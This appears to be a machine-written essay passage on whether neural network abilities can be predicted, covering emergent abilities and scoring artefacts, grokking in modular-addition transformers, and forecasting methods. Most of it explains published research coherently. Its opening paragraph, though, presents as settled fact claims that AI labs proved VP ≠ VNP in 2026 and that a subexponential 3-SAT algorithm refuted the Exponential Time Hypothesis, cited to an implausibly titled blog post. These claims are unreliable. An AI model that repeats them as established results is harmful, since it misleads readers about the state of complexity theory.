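Katz's theorem doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Checking a ReLU network is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Whether checking the network must be slow depends on whether P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. P versus NP remains open.

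The new 3-SAT algorithms have little practical effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms with this design are no faster than older ones until a problem has about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the algorithms contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which experts had relied on for more than 25 years, so the lack of a known shortcut is weaker evidence than it seemed that none exists.

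### Predicting the win but not the moves

Sometimes people can predict how a process will end without being able to predict its steps. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, because if they could have worked out its move in every position themselves, they would have played as well as it did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

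This expectation came from knowing how the program worked. Deep Blue searched through a huge number of continuations and chose moves that led to positions it rated highly. Someone who knows this, and that the program searches further and rates positions better than its opponent, can expect it to win without repeating the search. Many different games lead to checkmate, and a strong program steers towards one of them whatever its opponent does. Knowing the rules of the Game of Life doesn't help someone predict how the R pentomino will end, because nothing in the game steers the cells towards a particular result.

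The programmers had less reason to be confident than this may suggest. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996, and in the rematch a year later it won two games, lost one and drew three. Current chess programs are so much stronger than any human that it is almost safe to predict they will beat a person. When two programs are equally strong, the winner may be as hard to predict as the moves.

A weaker chess player can also predict some of a stronger one's moves. When a program loses its queen and can take the opponent's in return, most amateurs will guess that it will. Similarly, a draft model is right about most of the words but can still be wrong about the ones that decide the answer.

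## Whether abilities that appear suddenly with scale are unpredictable

Before training a large language model, engineers can often forecast how well it will predict text on average, but not which tasks it will be able to do. Deep Blue's programmers were in much the same position before a match. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed abilities that seemed to appear suddenly when models reached a certain size. They have argued ever since about whether these jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

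### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

A model's loss is its pretraining error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token), averaged over a large amount of text. As models grow, their loss falls in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. A simple version is

L(N) = (c/N)^a

where N is the number of weights, and c and a are positive numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. If a is 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights has about 79% of the loss. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.4 and then, after another tenfold increase, to 1.9. Engineers can train a few small models, estimate c and a, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

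The same engineers could not say what the larger model would be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called this combination paradoxical. They thought that predictable gains encourage companies to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate the consequences of releasing them.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named these surprises "emergent abilities" and defined them as abilities that smaller models don't have and larger models do. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing until the models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance.

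Three-digit addition became the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues listed many other cases. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10 billion weights, but clearly better at 70 to 280 billion.

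One of their cases shows that flat performance across model sizes can mislead researchers about what larger models will do. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, did no better than chance after seeing one example, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that it failed because it read text in only one direction, and they suggested trying a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM also read in only one direction, but it scored well above chance once it had 540 billion weights.

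Wei and colleagues point out that better training data may lower the scale at which an ability appears, and their list of such abilities shows that this scale also depends heavily on the method of testing. GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. When researchers trained another family of models to write out the intermediate steps, this began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million weights.

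Wei and colleagues concluded that no one can predict emergent abilities by simply extrapolating from smaller models. This is true if the only evidence is scores near zero, because those scores would look the same whether the ability was about to appear or never would. But some other measurement of the small models might have made the ability predictable.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. They start from a scaling law in which the loss L falls smoothly, so the chance of getting a single token right, exp(−L), rises smoothly. But an addition test usually gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and each has the same independent chance p of being right, the chance of a perfect answer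 is p^k.

With five tokens, this is enough to make a smooth improvement look sudden:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Counting only exact matches would show models going from almost complete failure to almost complete success, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady progress from the start.

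The scores for three-digit addition fit this explanation fairly well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The first two models are about one doubling apart in size (6 and 13 billion weights), and the last two are nearly four doublings apart (13 and 175 billion). The share of correct digits therefore rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling at first and 13 afterwards, so digit accuracy improves slightly more slowly where the published score seems to rise suddenly.

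Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored answers by exact match, performance jumped as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. They also generated many more test questions, because a model that gets one sum in ten thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a few hundred. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance.

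Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. Over 92% of the examples that researchers had labelled as emergent came from two methods, exact matching and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account. They also created a jump on purpose by using all-or-nothing scoring on small image networks whose abilities nobody had described as emergent.

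The formula is only approximate, because errors on different tokens are not independent. For example, failing to carry a 1 may cause a model to get two digits wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge this, but the measured curves still had roughly the predicted shape.

These results are good evidence that a jump in an exact-match score doesn't imply a sudden change inside the models. The jump still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a proof with one false step isn't a proof. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will produce a correct proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

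A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast. Suppose someone measures a per-token accuracy of 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in a larger one, and expects 0.9 in the next. For five-token answers, they would forecast 59% exact matches. If the per-token accuracy turned out to be 0.85 or 0.95, the score would be 44% or 77%. Exact matching magnifies small errors in the per-token forecast, just as it magnifies small improvements in the models, and the effect grows with answer length.

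Wei and colleagues had already discussed the scoring problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance, but they noted that this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also thought the lack of partial credit could at most partly explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong. The LaMDA results partly address this objection, since multiple-choice grading can itself produce a jump. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists still didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

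### Wrong answers and unpredictable scores

Choosing a smoother scoring method often isn't enough to make abilities predictable, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's performance followed the amount of computation used in its training.

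They first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability was strongly correlated with computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests consider only the listed options, so they then divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options. This reduced the share of strongly correlated questions to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

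Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore has to forecast the highest probability among the wrong options too, and for a given probability on the correct option, the probabilities on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

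These fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over a whole test. If some probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of the two was close to beating the correct answer. The Brier score is smoother than a right-or-wrong grade, but it didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong options and the correlation with computation was already weak before the score was calculated. So a smooth metric can remove the appearance of a jump without making the score much easier to forecast.

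Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as computation increased, so it might be possible to fit a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. They left open whether such trends would be accurate enough for prediction. They also cited work by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. The average is easier to predict than any single case here, as it was for the prompts and training runs described earlier.

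### Thresholds, lucky runs and early warnings

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. Models of different sizes did about equally well on a test if their losses were the same. On some tests, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell below a certain threshold, then improved steadily. The same pattern appeared with continuous scores, so all-or-nothing grading can't fully explain it. On this account, loss helps predict when an ability will appear only if the threshold is already known, because chance-level scores don't show where it is.

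Luck can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Networks that start from different random weights may end up with different abilities, even if their size and data are the same. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers and tested them on tasks such as handling inputs longer than those in their training data. Often, some networks succeeded, others failed, and few fell in between. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

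Suppose a network scores either 25% or 75%, and the chance of the higher score is 10% for small networks, 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones. The average score rises smoothly from 30% to 50% to 70%. But a company that can afford only one run at each size will probably see a jump from 25% to 75%, which is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one. In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count this split between runs among the discontinuities that remain after researchers switch to continuous metrics. In such a case, anyone forecasting a network's score before training could give only the probability of each outcome.

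In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues made the most direct attempt to forecast emergent abilities, using fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models with different amounts of data, recorded how far each amount moved the threshold at which the ability appeared, and used the pattern to estimate the threshold without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

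This method predicted an ability that was emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense while the models' ordinary scores were still at chance, which refutes the idea that such abilities are unpredictable in principle. But a factor of four is small. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation to train as the 13-billion-weight version. The method also requires a test for the ability, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought of.

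### The loss curve bends

Until 2026, both sides could agree that loss was predictable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a private collection of its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

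A scaling law doesn't predict this acceleration. If computation grows by the same factor each year, the simple law above implies that loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute decline should get smaller each year. But the METR graph plots loss against release dates, while a scaling law relates loss to weights, data or computation. The law could still hold if OpenAI suddenly began using much more computation. If OpenAI found better training methods instead, the old values of c and a no longer apply, and a forecast based on them would have been wrong. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, but doesn't give separate figures for research and computing.

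Some of the change may also come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI had little text that its models had not seen in training. OpenAI made the token change with GPT-4o in 2024, so it's unlikely to explain a bend in 2026.

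Pachocki's article also lists the loss at which several abilities appeared. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. These differences in loss are small. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

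Pachocki can forecast from what happened before that something important will happen at a given loss, but he can't tell from the loss what to test for. Ganguli and colleagues described the same combination nearly five years earlier, although the models changed enormously in between.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to how capable a finished model is, because later training can add a great deal without changing it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point in Anthropic's response to Pachocki. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that combines many tests:

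| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal ability therefore seems to apply only to models that have just finished pretraining.

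General measures of capability have also had breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several types of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. OpenAI's loss barely changed when those models arrived. In 2026, however, the loss curve bent while two capability indices stayed on trend. People who tracked only one kind of curve would therefore have missed a change in the other. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers may affect the indices but not the loss.

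### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems and neuroscience, think the whole dispute has used the wrong idea of emergence. In their account, a system has an emergent property when a few high-level variables are enough to predict what it does, without the low-level details. Replacing many details with a few such variables is called coarse-graining. For example, engineers can use fluid dynamics to predict how air or water flows from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without following the position and momentum of each molecule.

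This definition doesn't require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that doesn't work until the programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance then jumps from nothing to perfect, but nobody would call the result emergent. Surprise isn't good evidence of emergence either, because it depends on what the observer expected. An ability may surprise people only because they don't know how many similar examples were in the training data.

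They also doubt the comparison with physical phase transitions, such as water freezing. Temperature is a single quantity that contains no information about ice. The "scale" on a graph of language models stands for billions of individually adjusted weights and a huge body of human writing, which may contain detailed information about the ability. Training could simply put that information into the network piece by piece. To show that a network has an emergent ability, researchers would have to look inside it and find the high-level variables it uses.

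Krakauer and colleagues give OthelloGPT as an example of a promising case. Researchers trained this transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The example involves no sudden jump in ability and no increase in the network's size. If the network relies on this representation, someone who knows the board position can predict which moves it will treat as legal without following its arithmetic. But Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that it does so weak, and cite another study that describes the network as a large collection of rules of thumb.

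On Krakauer and colleagues' account, emergence makes a system easier to predict. Wei and colleagues' definition suggests the opposite, and so does Bedau's, which requires that nobody can derive the property without simulation. Addition supports Krakauer and colleagues' view. Before a model has learned to add, its answer to 248 + 375 could be almost any number, and the surest way to find out is to run it. Once it has learned, anyone can predict the answer by doing the sum, which takes far less computation than a forward pass through billions of weights.

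Krakauer and colleagues would want more than correct sums, because a network could also produce those from a large memorised table. The difference would matter for prediction, because a person who knows that the network has a general method for carrying digits can expect it to handle sums that were not in its training data, while a memorised table would not help with those sums.

Wei and colleagues could reply that this concerns a different prediction. A high-level description helps people predict a network that already exists, once they have discovered the description, but the dispute over emergent abilities is about networks that nobody has trained yet. Someone might understand the 6-billion-weight model perfectly and still not know that a larger one will add correctly, because the variables that describe the larger model's method, such as a carried digit, may not exist in the smaller one.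 The same reorganisation would then make the large model easier to predict from the inside and harder to predict from the small one. Krakauer and colleagues have little ground to object, since their conditions for emergence include rapid changes that create a new organisation and call for a new description.

A rise in exact matches from 3% to 95% can come from steady improvement on single tokens, a lucky training run, or a new method inside the network. The scores look the same in all three cases, so researchers can't infer an internal reorganisation from the jump alone. They have to examine the network's internal workings while the ability develops.

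## A sudden change explained in full: a network that learned modular addition

The sudden change that researchers understand best occurred in a very small transformer learning addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network soon got all its training examples right but failed on new ones for thousands of rounds of training. Then, over a fairly short period, it learned to solve those too.

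### Right on the training examples, wrong on the rest

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this kind of delay in *Grokking* (2022) and called it grokking. They trained small transformers on part of an operation table, like a multiplication table with cells missing, and tested them on the missing cells. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so a network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

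In the main example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Its answers for the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million steps to become almost perfect.

Nobody could have predicted this change from the accuracy scores. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. Power and colleagues had examples of both. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks only memorised the training examples, even when these made up 95% of the table.

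### Adding by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113, and then studied its weights.

The network had arranged the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 means moving k/113 of the way round. The number a is therefore at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network adds two numbers a and b in three stages:

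1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of wₖa and wₖb for a few frequencies.
2. The attention mechanism and a layer of ReLU units combine them, in effect using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. The output weights use a similar identity to compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, and add up the results for all the frequencies.

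The score for an answer c is therefore roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer, this happens at every frequency. The network never has to subtract 113, because that would only change each angle by whole turns, which doesn't change its cosine.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. Take a = 3 and b = 5, which add up to 8, or 1 modulo 7, and use frequencies 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 1, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and 5 has −0.223 and −0.975. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, which is the cosine of the number 1. The scores for all seven answers are:

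| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would still win, with a score of 1 to 0.62 for both 0 and 2. Modulo 113, the margin would almost disappear. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, just short of the 113 in a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

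### Testing the explanation by removing parts

Researchers who look for waves in a network may find some that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting the sines and cosines of the key frequencies from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

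These results show that the network needs these frequencies and works better without the others. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 of its 512 hidden units don't closely follow a single frequency, so someone who wants an exact score still has to run the network. But the explanation does cover why the right answer gets the highest score, including for pairs the network never saw in training.

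Havlík cites grokking to support his view that nobody can deduce from a description of a network's units how the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues did so for this network, but the model was tiny, it had a single task, and the work took a great deal of manual effort.

### What changed before the scores did

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures:

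- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the general method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network stops relying on memory and starts relying on the general method.

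With these measures, they divided the training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary losses | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
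| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

For 8,000 epochs the ordinary losses barely moved while the network learned the general method. The test loss dropped only when the network got rid of the memorised answers, which had interfered with the general method on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training algorithm that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate answers, so weight decay favours it.

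The internal change was gradual, though the decline in restricted loss changed pace when the jump began. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or some similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' million-step run on division generalised with neither. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which grokking can happen without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. The delay also isn't a fixed property of the task. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like these.

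### Another way to add

Two networks that both add perfectly may use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which also places the numbers around a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs.

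On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

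The Pizza's score for an answer has an extra factor:

|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart by removing all but one circle from each network. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With all its circles, the Pizza network made no mistakes, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

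Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a transformer's attention they replaced with a fixed average of the inputs. Networks with little attention learned the Pizza, and those above a certain level learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was about 6% to 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods mostly unexplained. A researcher who has explained one network therefore can't assume that the next one works the same way, even if both get every answer right.

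Knowing the algorithm also lets us predict how the network scores wrong answers, which we couldn't do if we knew only that it adds correctly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived a formula for the scores of a simplified two-layer network. When the network adds 3 and 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The next highest are 6 and 10, the doubles of the two inputs, with 4.75 each, and all other answers score −1.

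He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value or the square of the input, but did no better than guessing with the cube or the unchanged input. This is because the ReLU of x equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel out across the units, so the network depends only on the |x|/2 terms.

### Predicting which frequencies a network will use

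Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted which frequencies the network would use. They trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four learned the same algorithm, but one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

He and colleagues showed how the starting weights determine this in two-layer networks. At first, each unit's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. During training, a frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if the waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned. An early lead therefore grows until a single frequency dominates the unit. They proved that the dominant frequency is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned. Someone could therefore predict a unit's final frequency from the starting weights, without training the network.

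The proof applies to networks that start with very small weights, train on every possible pair and use the square instead of the ReLU as their activation function. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had attention and trained on 30% of the pairs, so the result doesn't directly predict its frequencies. But in the simpler networks, the frequencies can be predicted without running the training, even though they looked like pure chance. This counts against Havlík's suggestion that the only way to find out what training will produce is to carry it out.

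### Predicting when the jump will come

The five networks also generalised at different times, although all had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when a network would generalise. They had found the key frequencies in the finished network and then gone back to the earlier versions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism in this way.

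Excluded loss can be measured without knowing in advance which frequencies the network will use. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. Someone who had already studied one such network could apply this version to another during training, but they would still need a rule for predicting from the measurement when the change will happen.

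Researchers have since looked for such rules. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a measure of the network's internal disorder that gave about 12,000 steps' warning on average. This measure accounted for only about half of the variation in the time remaining, because networks with different random starting weights approached the threshold at different speeds.

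A warning is of little use if it also appears in networks that never generalise, so Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, also counted false alarms, using 466 training runs. For networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, a forecast based on several internal signals came a median of 10,400 steps early, or 60% of the delay. But it failed when Howe changed the training procedure. On arithmetic tasks, no method could keep false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than those that did.

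It may be easier to predict whether grokking will happen at all. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared how long networks of different sizes took to learn division modulo a prime number and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks memorised slowly, so they found the general method first and showed no delay. Larger networks memorised faster, and the delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became quicker than finding the general method.

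Song and Ye fitted formulas to results for primes up to 139, then calculated that no network size would show the delay consistently for primes above about 168. The boundary was only approximate, but at 197 and 199 none of the sizes they tested showed a delay in all ten runs. Nanda and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their networks generalised immediately when trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 401. A larger prime gives a network more examples to memorise.

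As Barez and colleagues recount, Vikrant Varma and colleagues used the same idea in 2023 to predict an effect nobody had seen. They explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a general one that produces the same confidence with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general one doesn't. They inferred that a network that had generalised should go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples. They called this "ungrokking", and experiments confirmed it.

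### Delayed learning in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it first. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in models with 35 to 130 million weights. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. They then separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

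For five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. A sixth type showed no delay. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced gaps as large, so the delay is unlikely to be due to chance. But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the model had memorised them.

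*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a larger language model, on mathematics, code and question answering. Muckatira and colleagues object that the model was tested after fine-tuning, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone.

Howe's best forecasts were for an ability whose mechanism researchers already knew. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, the head predicts "B". It relies on another part that records which token came before each one, so that part should form first. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Tracking the earlier part gave a median of 975 steps' warning, compared with 50 for the best rule based on the training loss.

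Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new networks without changing it. It gave the right interval for all ten wider networks and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule, which predicted that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared, worked better. It was correct for all five networks trained at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

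The warning could also be false. In a language where keeping track of the previous token was useful in itself, the earlier part formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. These false alarms disappeared when the warning also required a small improvement in the network's behaviour. Howe cautions that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that companies train their largest models only once, so there is no set of similar runs for calibrating a forecast.

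## What has been traced inside large language models

Unlike the network that learned modular addition, a large language model does many tasks with the same weights, so researchers usually trace one behaviour at a time, or even a single answer. In several cases they began with a behaviour that surprised them and found at least part of its cause.

### From units to a graph of features

Most individual units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so they are a poor starting point for explaining its outputs. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it must spread each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something people can name, such as a city, a rhyme or a tone of voice.

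Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic finds features and follows their effects on each other:

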